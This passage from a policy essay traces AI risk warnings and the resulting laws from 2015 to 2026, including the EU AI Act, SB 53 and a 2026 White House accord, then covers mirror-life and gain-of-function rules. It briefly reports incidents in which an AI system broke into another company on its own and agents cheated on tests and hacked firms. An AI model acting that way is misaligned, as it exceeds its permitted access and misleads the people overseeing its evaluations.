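The warnings probably had much less effect on whether anyone would build advanced AI. Selman attributed the acceleration of the early 2010s to faster computers, more data, and unprecedented commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu. Those companies would have continued without Bostrom's book. The warnings more plausibly affected who joined the competition, how soon they joined, and how much the new companies said about safety. This was a poor result for people who had hoped to slow development, though Good had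 argued in 1965 for building such machines early.

### Was it too early to act?

One defence of governments is that they had nothing useful to regulate before 2014. No system could do what Good or Vinge described, and nobody knew which method would eventually work. Modern AI depends on neural networks, layers of simple computing units that learn from examples. Selman recalled that the field had not predicted the success of neural networks, and that many researchers had moved away from them beforehand. A law passed in 2009 might well have covered the wrong programs. Even in about 2014, Selman thought restricting a technology such as face recognition, which already had many uses, would be much harder than banning autonomous lethal drones.

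This is a strong argument against early limits on AI research, but a much weaker one against preparation. Before any dangerous machine existed, a government could have paid for the research on verifying complex systems that the 2009 panel itself recommended, trained officials to test software, or asked a permanent committee to draft rules that would apply once systems reached certain abilities. Wiener had warned in 1960 that if people began to study fast machines only after something went wrong, their understanding might come too late to help.

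Some early preparation would have been wasted. Yudkowsky compared hoping that neural networks would become intelligent to practising alchemy, so a programme based on his technical views in 2006 might have neglected the approach that later succeeded. But he correctly predicted that researchers might build powerful systems without deeply understanding how they worked. Research on testing and verification would have been useful whichever method succeeded, and would have cost little compared with what companies soon spent on AI.

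The essays gave officials little help in preparing for AI risk. Altman did not ask for regulation until 2015, 64 years after Turing's talk. Before then, the best-known authors never asked governments for a modest research programme or an advisory committee, though governments might well have refused.

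## AI warnings and AI rules, 2015–2026

Between January 2015 and November 2026, AI researchers and company heads signed at least eight widely reported statements about the dangers of AI. Their requests ranged from more research to a ban on superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than people. During the same period, the European Union, California and New York passed binding rules for the most powerful AI models. These rules mainly require companies to assess and disclose risks. None includes the pause, the ban or the international limits requested in the most famous warnings.

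### Letters before ChatGPT

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit in the Boston area, called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" in an open letter. Stephen Hawking, Musk, Hassabis and thousands of others signed it. Anyone with money could fund this research, and Musk gave $10 million within days. FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams that summer, so the letter reached "funded study" without government help.

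A second letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), in July 2015, asked for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Diplomats had already begun to discuss such weapons at the United Nations, but eleven years later they had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. According to FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), ministers and UN officials asked states in September 2026 to begin negotiating that November.

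In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, where participants adopted 23 principles, each with at least 90 per cent support. They agreed that developers should not cut corners on safety to win a race, and that systems able to improve or copy themselves needed strict controls. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all signed. Several signatories went on to lead the competition they had agreed to restrain. The principles were not binding, and California's legislature only passed a resolution supporting them.

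### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a letter published the following March, FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also asked for dedicated regulators, audits and tracking of large computing clusters. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month the letter was published.

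Few of the signatories ran a laboratory that would have had to stop work, unlike the biologists who signed the 1974 letter. The leading laboratories were competing for customers, and no public funder could make them stop by withholding grants.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The statement proposed no policy and was addressed to no one in particular, which probably made it easier for rivals to sign together. Heads of government were soon quoting it, although similar vagueness had not helped Joy.

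### Summits, institutes and promises

The first American response was voluntary. In 2023, 15 companies made safety commitments to President Biden, and Apple joined them a year later (White House, 2024). In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that used a Korean War-era law to make companies tell the government when they trained a very large model and share the results of their safety tests. These duties were binding, although most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies. President Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

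In November 2023 Britain held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm but imposed no obligations. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, and several other countries later founded their own.

The British institute tests models and studies how to make them safer, but companies give it access voluntarily and it cannot block a release. Although it is a standing body, it does not restrict anyone, so it does not count as institutional action here. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

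At a second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks would make them hold a model back. Legislators later turned promises of this kind into law.

### What the laws require

| Law | Companies covered | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models (duties since August 2025) | Developers offering such models in the EU, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations | Document the model and summarise its training data. For the largest models, also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents |
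| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties falling on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, on terms close to California's | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

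The European law has the strongest enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, order its developer to reduce a risk, or take the model off the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

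All three are binding rules, the top step of the outcome scale, but none limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop it. The two American laws largely hold companies to frameworks they write themselves. Civil society groups objected to this, among other things, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), complaining that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits".

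Congress has passed no comparable law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Red lines without an agreement

In September 2025 a coalition of campaigners launched a call for "red lines", limits that no AI developer or user may cross. The signatories wanted governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel Prize winners, two former heads of state and senior staff at leading AI companies.

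The request specified a recipient and a date, but the campaign left governments to decide what the agreement would contain. CoinGeek, a trade news site, reported that the campaign endorsed no specific red line and offered only examples, such as forbidding AI systems to decide on a nuclear launch.

A month later FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed it. More than 100,000 others followed, but no government has adopted the ban.

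Governments will almost certainly miss the red-lines deadline. In early December 2026 they had no such agreement, and the most ambitious proposals were for later years. On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to create a global framework for AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Six days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always control AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to make a deal in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

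Even so, the idea has gained official supporters. In March 2026 former presidents and prime ministers joined Nobel laureates and AI experts in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body to verify compliance and convene governments when AI passed agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

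Those absences matter more than the number of signatures, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Both countries attend the meetings. Brookings (2026) describes a G7 summit in France where AI executives joined the leaders at the table, followed in July by a UN dialogue in Geneva for all 193 member states. But it saw the divide between the two countries growing. The Greek news site Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico story of 4 December, reports that Burnham's plan must also overcome American reservations.

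### The companies ask for a slower pace

By 2026 the most prominent warnings came from people building the technology. In July, employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The statement had 1,134 signatories at release (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

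The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The essays of earlier decades lacked this kind of modest request to a named government for preparation. The closest official step since then has been a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September.

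Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on safety could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development.
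3. The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But on 14 September Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

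On 29 September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it does not require anyone to stop or limit any work.

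Five days later Trump named his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the force's other members, who come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The force's task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

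Trump gave little sign in his remarks that he wanted binding rules. Basu reports that on the morning of the accord, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely.

At the end of the month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for Congress to pass, based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of AI development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced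 AI first.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's proposal. VandeHei and Allen summed up Washington's response in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". Anthropic showed the clearest restraint by pushing back its release schedule and delaying the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

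### Why Britain founded its institute

The British government decided to set up a task force on large AI models before the pause letter appeared. It announced the plan in a foreign policy review on 13 March 2023 and provided £100 million in April. At that stage ministers mainly wanted to build British expertise and help public services adopt the technology. ChatGPT's success explains the decision much better than any warning does.

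The task force's purpose then changed quickly. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The extinction statement appeared six days later. In June Sunak announced the Bletchley summit and the government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the task force. Hogarth had published an essay in April on slowing the race to "God-like AI". By autumn the task force was working mostly on extreme risks, and it became the AI Safety Institute.

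Sunak quoted the extinction statement in his speech announcing the institute on 26 October 2023. Citing a warning while announcing an action is fairly good evidence that the warning had influence, though politicians also quote experts to justify what they already want to do. Sunak wanted to attract AI companies to Britain and give the country a leading role abroad. He said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand.

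It therefore seems that ChatGPT prompted the funding and the warnings shaped the mission, but neither led to legal powers. The government also wanted the companies' investment, which gave it good reason to prefer a testing laboratory to a regulator.

### How the EU came to regulate general models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. Its draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not cover models that people could adapt to almost any use. FLI and other groups objected to this gap the same year. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the talks among member states, proposed rules to fill it. The member states adopted their version on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT came out, but left most of the details for later.

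So neither the chatbot nor the pause letter started the work on general models, but both affected what followed. In April 2023 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators and ten colleagues publicly replied to the pause letter. They disagreed with parts of the letter but shared the concern about "very powerful" AI and promised rules for such systems. Parliament adopted such rules in June. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech.

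Companies lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to keep its general-purpose systems out of the law's strictest category. In November, after a campaign by Mistral, a French start-up advised by a former French digital minister, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The December compromise kept the duties binding but applied the more demanding ones only to the largest models.

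Among the risks to consider, the Act's final text lists problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from AI safety research. ChatGPT's popularity cannot explain that wording, which reflects the earlier warnings. An AI Act would have passed without either the letters or ChatGPT. But once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, legislators could hardly leave out the models behind them, and the people who had been warning about loss of control helped determine what the rules covered.

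### Lobbying and incidents in the United States

The people warning about AI had a more direct link to the law in California. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and to hire outside auditors, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophes. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice.

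The experts recommended transparency in June 2025, and Scott Wiener revised SB 53, a narrower bill, to match. It left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability. Newsom signed it in September 2025, when no AI system had yet caused a disaster. People worried about catastrophe had raised the subject and provided the first draft, and company opposition had helped remove the strictest requirements.

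Federal policy has responded more to events than to warnings. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model showed unusually strong hacking abilities. In *White House working group on AI*, a statement for FLI, Hardin (2026) called it "a wakeup call" while the White House was considering testing models before release. On 5 May, CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several developers for early access to their models. The consultancy EY reports that the administration shelved a draft order after industry and White House officials worried about its effect on innovation. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He later signed a voluntary version without a ceremony, according to Fortune (2026).

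More serious incidents followed. The July letter appeared after an OpenAI system broke into another AI company on its own, which ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) called an extensive security incident at OpenAI. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of laws in three states described agents that cheated on tests and hacked real companies as "a warning shot to us all". Basu presents the White House accord as Washington's response to these failures.

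Together, the incidents and the warnings of 2026 produced only a voluntary accord. Because they came at the same time, it is difficult to say which led to it. The incidents made the employees' argument concrete, and the argument gave officials a reason to treat the incidents as more than ordinary software faults.

Members of Congress have offered explanations for the lack of a law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, listed simpler tasks that Congress had failed to finish, including election security and the budget. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but little came of it. Partisan division and an approaching election made agreement harder.

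Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only in a crisis. That could be true of treaties, but the EU and California both passed AI laws before any AI disaster. The hacks of 2026 have not been enough to produce strong regulation in Washington, where the president opposes it and his party has largely deferred to him. A worse incident might change that, or it might only lead to another voluntary accord.

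### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think that AI companies warn about their products to profit from the rules that follow. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025 and called its strategy "fear-mongering". He repeated the charge after Amodei's November 2026 essay. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with a single family of models can easily absorb but businesses that produce many small custom models cannot.

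Writers on the left share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that lawmakers and the White House increasingly saw AI executives as a political liability.

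Amodei answered Sacks in 2025 by pointing out that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer about existing American laws, but it does not settle what a future federal law would cost smaller firms. Safety advocates also reply that small models can be dangerous, especially when anyone can download and modify them. The two replies conflict, because exempting small developers leaves out some of the models the advocates worry about, and covering those developers imposes the costs that Sacks complains of.

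The companies' lobbying also counts against a simple version of the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules mainly helped large firms. In 2025 Brockman helped to fund a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict state rules. This record better fits the suspicion that companies support regulation in general but resist the versions that would cost them most. Commercial interest also can't explain the warnings of Hinton, Bengio and the retired heads of government, who have no AI models to sell.

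A company can also stand to profit from a rule that is needed, as DuPont did from the limits on CFCs. But independent chemists had discovered the danger to the ozone layer and could check it with their own measurements, whereas AI companies hold much of the evidence about their most powerful models. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank examiners, because bank examiners have government penalties behind them. Amodei's second essay partly meets this objection, since he now wants Congress to make the evaluators compulsory. The groups behind AI Safety Connect's statement want more independence. They would let auditors decide what to test and publish the results themselves, and would give a public authority the power to enforce the rules.

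## Mirror life and gain-of-function research, 2011–2026

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules could infect people, animals and plants, which would have little defence against them. Nobody had made such a bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Nineteen months later, the US government barred federal funding for creating one. The ban appeared in a footnote to a policy on gain-of-function research, which gives viruses and other germs dangerous new abilities. Scientists had been arguing about that research since 2011.

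### How a mirror bacterium could escape attack

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Living things overwhelmingly use "left-handed" amino acids in their proteins and "right-handed" building blocks in their DNA and RNA. These molecules have to fit together to work, and Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compared them to hands and gloves in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

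A mirror bacterium would contain the reversed form of every such molecule. Given suitable food, it would work just like the ordinary bacterium it copied, because its parts would still fit one another. Somebody would have to build it, because evolution cannot reverse every molecule at once and so could not produce one from existing life.

The danger would come from contact with ordinary life, as Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explained:

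- Immune systems. Bodies detect and destroy germs with molecules shaped to fit ordinary ones. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting-up that normally helps to trigger antibodies, and did not reliably trigger them.
- Predators. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume it.
- Food. Some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on those alone. A mirror version could do the same.

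Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. A mirror bacterium might instead multiply unchecked. Adamala and her co-authors could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

They also distrusted the kind of biological containment that Sydney Brenner had promoted at Asilomar. Designers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but the bacterium might evolve to survive without it, or someone might deliberately remove the safeguard.

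### The 1992 letter and what changed

Chemists reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992. In response, two Purdue University chemists, Brewster and Laskowski, wrote in a short letter to *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", and that anyone planning to make life should consider this in detail before starting (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). No rule or study followed. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told Ornes (2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*) that the argument was almost entirely theoretical at the time.

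Funders later paid for work towards what the letter had warned about. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, recalled that everybody there thought the idea was cool. The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a team seeking to design and build mirror cells, according to Ireland. Chinese, German and European funders supported related work.

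Glass blames specialisation for the oversight. Chemists did not know how far biologists had come in building cells from non-living parts, and biologists did not know that chemists were making ever-larger mirror molecules. The meeting included no immunologist and no specialist in infectious disease.

The later warning, about mirror life, began with people whose job was to look for catastrophic risks. By around 2016, staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had begun compiling research on extreme biological risks. From 2019 it funded Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt grew alarmed, and in February 2022 he described the problem to Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman also hoped there was a flaw, but none of the leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists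 he consulted found one.

By late 2023 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. It included Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant and told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk herself. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, first assumed that antibodies could recognise any shape. He changed his mind when he saw that the earlier steps of an immune response depend on handedness. Glass recalled feeling ill when he realised what his own work might make possible.

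Technical progress made the danger less remote than in 1992, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2019 the same progress had produced only enthusiasm. The difference after 2019 was that somebody had the time and money to investigate the hazard, and then brought together the specialists who each understood part of it.

### What the scientists asked for

The *Science* paper came with a 299-page technical report on how someone might make mirror bacteria and what harm they could do. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute, the authors worked in nine countries, including China, India and Brazil. An earlier manuscript, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, lists 19 of them as contributors to the technical report. Glass chaired the group with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life. Some members had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

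Unless strong evidence of safety emerged, Adamala and colleagues wanted nobody to create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards. They recommended several measures:

- Authorities should not permit research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and funders should state that they will not support it.
- Governments and others should prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.
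- They should consider monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA, and passing further laws.

The 2024 group wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for research and medicine, and thought most work on synthetic cells should continue. This made its request easy to grant. The group also believed that nobody was still actively trying to make a mirror bacterium, so its request, unlike that of Berg's group, would not interrupt anyone's plans.

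To prepare the people they wanted to persuade, members of the group also briefed the White House, the NIH, the National Science Foundation, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments before publication. Glass told Ornes that they had reached the Chinese government indirectly.

### Pledges, meetings and a proposed moratorium

The first public support came from scientists. At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, some participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that several of the authors had helped to found, then supported further discussion. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and, in September, in Manchester, where they discussed the safety, ethics and diplomacy of synthetic life, according to Nautilus.

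Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, promised not to pay for research aimed at mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, did much less. Ireland reports that the agency only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further than the funders and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The committee is advisory, so its recommendation did not bind any laboratory. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's Scientific Advisory Board noted in a brief on mirror life that progress on mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to create. United Nations University calls for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

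The fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, which took place in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025. The Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the 26 presentations without offering a consensus. Participants saw many benefits and few risks in mirror molecules. They disagreed about whether self-replicating mirror cells would be dangerous in nature, and noted that significant evidence was missing. One participant thought it premature to choose measures for reducing the risk.

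By early 2026, the warning's result on the outcome scale was voluntary restraint. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not even agreed to avoid work leading directly to mirror life. He told Ireland that such an agreement seemed "a simple ask".

### Doubts about the danger and the timing

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has published the most detailed case against early restrictions. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) called mirror organisms "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His laboratory took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain anyone had reported. Since 2016 it has also been trying to make a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins, and he expected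 this to take years more. A working cell needs hundreds to thousands of components, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living cells.

Zhu compared early limits on research to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He proposed that governments treat the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell as a checkpoint. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to write rules and would know more by then.

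His plan depends on a long gap between the two achievements. Adamala and colleagues argue that once scientists can build an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, the same method would work with mirror parts. The gap would therefore shrink if chemists had learned to make those parts by then, as Zhu's laboratory is trying to do. He also has a stake in keeping such research free of restrictions. But his evidence that the work has been slow is hard to dismiss, and the 2024 authors agreed that success was at least a decade away.

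Other critics question how dangerous mirror life would be. Glycans, the complex carbohydrates on cell surfaces, occur in nature in both left- and right-handed forms, so an immune system might recognise a mirror bacterium by its glycans. Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity.

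Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium. Fady's centre has listed such experiments and is offering grants for them. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium. Ireland describes the evidence on immune evasion as less certain. The case that mirror bacteria could cause a global catastrophe therefore rests on sound reasoning about molecules that nobody has tested in a living cell.

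The two sides are closer than their public statements suggest. Zhu accepts that a ban on creating anything, mirror-image or not, that could endanger health or the environment should be uncontroversial. They disagree mainly about the steps leading to a mirror organism, especially making mirror ribosomes. Zhu wants the ribosomes because they could greatly speed up drug discovery. Adamala would stop short of making them because she thinks getting from there to a living mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Even Ellington suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

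### Gain-of-function research, 2011–2024

The dispute over gain-of-function research began with experiments that laboratories had already finished. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Supporters said the work would show which natural mutations to watch for and help vaccine makers prepare. Critics feared an altered virus might escape, or that the papers would tell others how to make one.

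That December, the US government's biosecurity advisers asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details from the two studies. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year. The advisers changed their minds after seeing revised papers, and both studies appeared in full by June. The government also began requiring its agencies to review experiments on 15 dangerous germs and toxins when the work might produce any of seven results, such as making a germ spread more easily.

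Stricter action followed accidents in the summer of 2014. A federal laboratory may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax, and government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Neither involved gain-of-function work, but they made laboratory safety a public issue. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and other scientists asked for a halt to experiments that could create pandemic germs until someone had properly assessed the risks. That October, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS.

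The NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review of proposals likely to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens. The review was a binding condition of funding, as the pause had been, but the reviewers considered only a handful of projects, partly because the agency funding the work decided which ones to send them.

Gain-of-function research was harder to restrict than mirror life because it had working laboratories, grants and respected defenders who expected it to save lives. Specialists who agreed that an experiment was risky could still disagree about whether to do it. How well the critics argued had little to do with the difference.

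### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

COVID-19 changed the politics of gain-of-function research. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, but the possibility of a laboratory origin led many Republicans to believe that the government had financed reckless research. The Biden administration wrote a stricter review policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

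Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University molecular biologist and leading critic of such work, praised the order as a "major step", according to Reason (2025). Others were disappointed that it did not impose a permanent ban at once. In July 2025 the NIH suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

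The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) prohibits federal funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes closely follow the seven in the 2012 policy, which required only a review and covered a short list of germs. The new policy covers any biological agent. A single independent board must review projects that might fall under the prohibition. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

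The main text never mentions mirror life. A footnote to the first outcome, "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent", adds: "This includes creation of mirror organisms." The same sentence appears in a footnote to the definitions. It grants the 2024 authors' main request to the largest public funder of biology, but leaves several gaps:

- Private work. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report prohibited research paid for by others, but the government only "strongly" encourages them to stop it. It says that ending all such research in the United States would require "additional statutory action", and has asked officials to explore the options.
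- Foreign work. The ban follows American money abroad, but the United States can only encourage other governments to stop what they fund themselves.
- Precursors. The policy does not mention mirror genomes, proteins or ribosomes. The new board might review an experiment on them if experts saw a realistic chance that it would lead to a prohibited result.
- Computer work. Scientists may still design organisms on a computer, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

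The footnote counts as a binding rule on the outcome scale, but the policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance and until mid-January 2027 to write the conditions into every grant. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies finish. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in September that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research.

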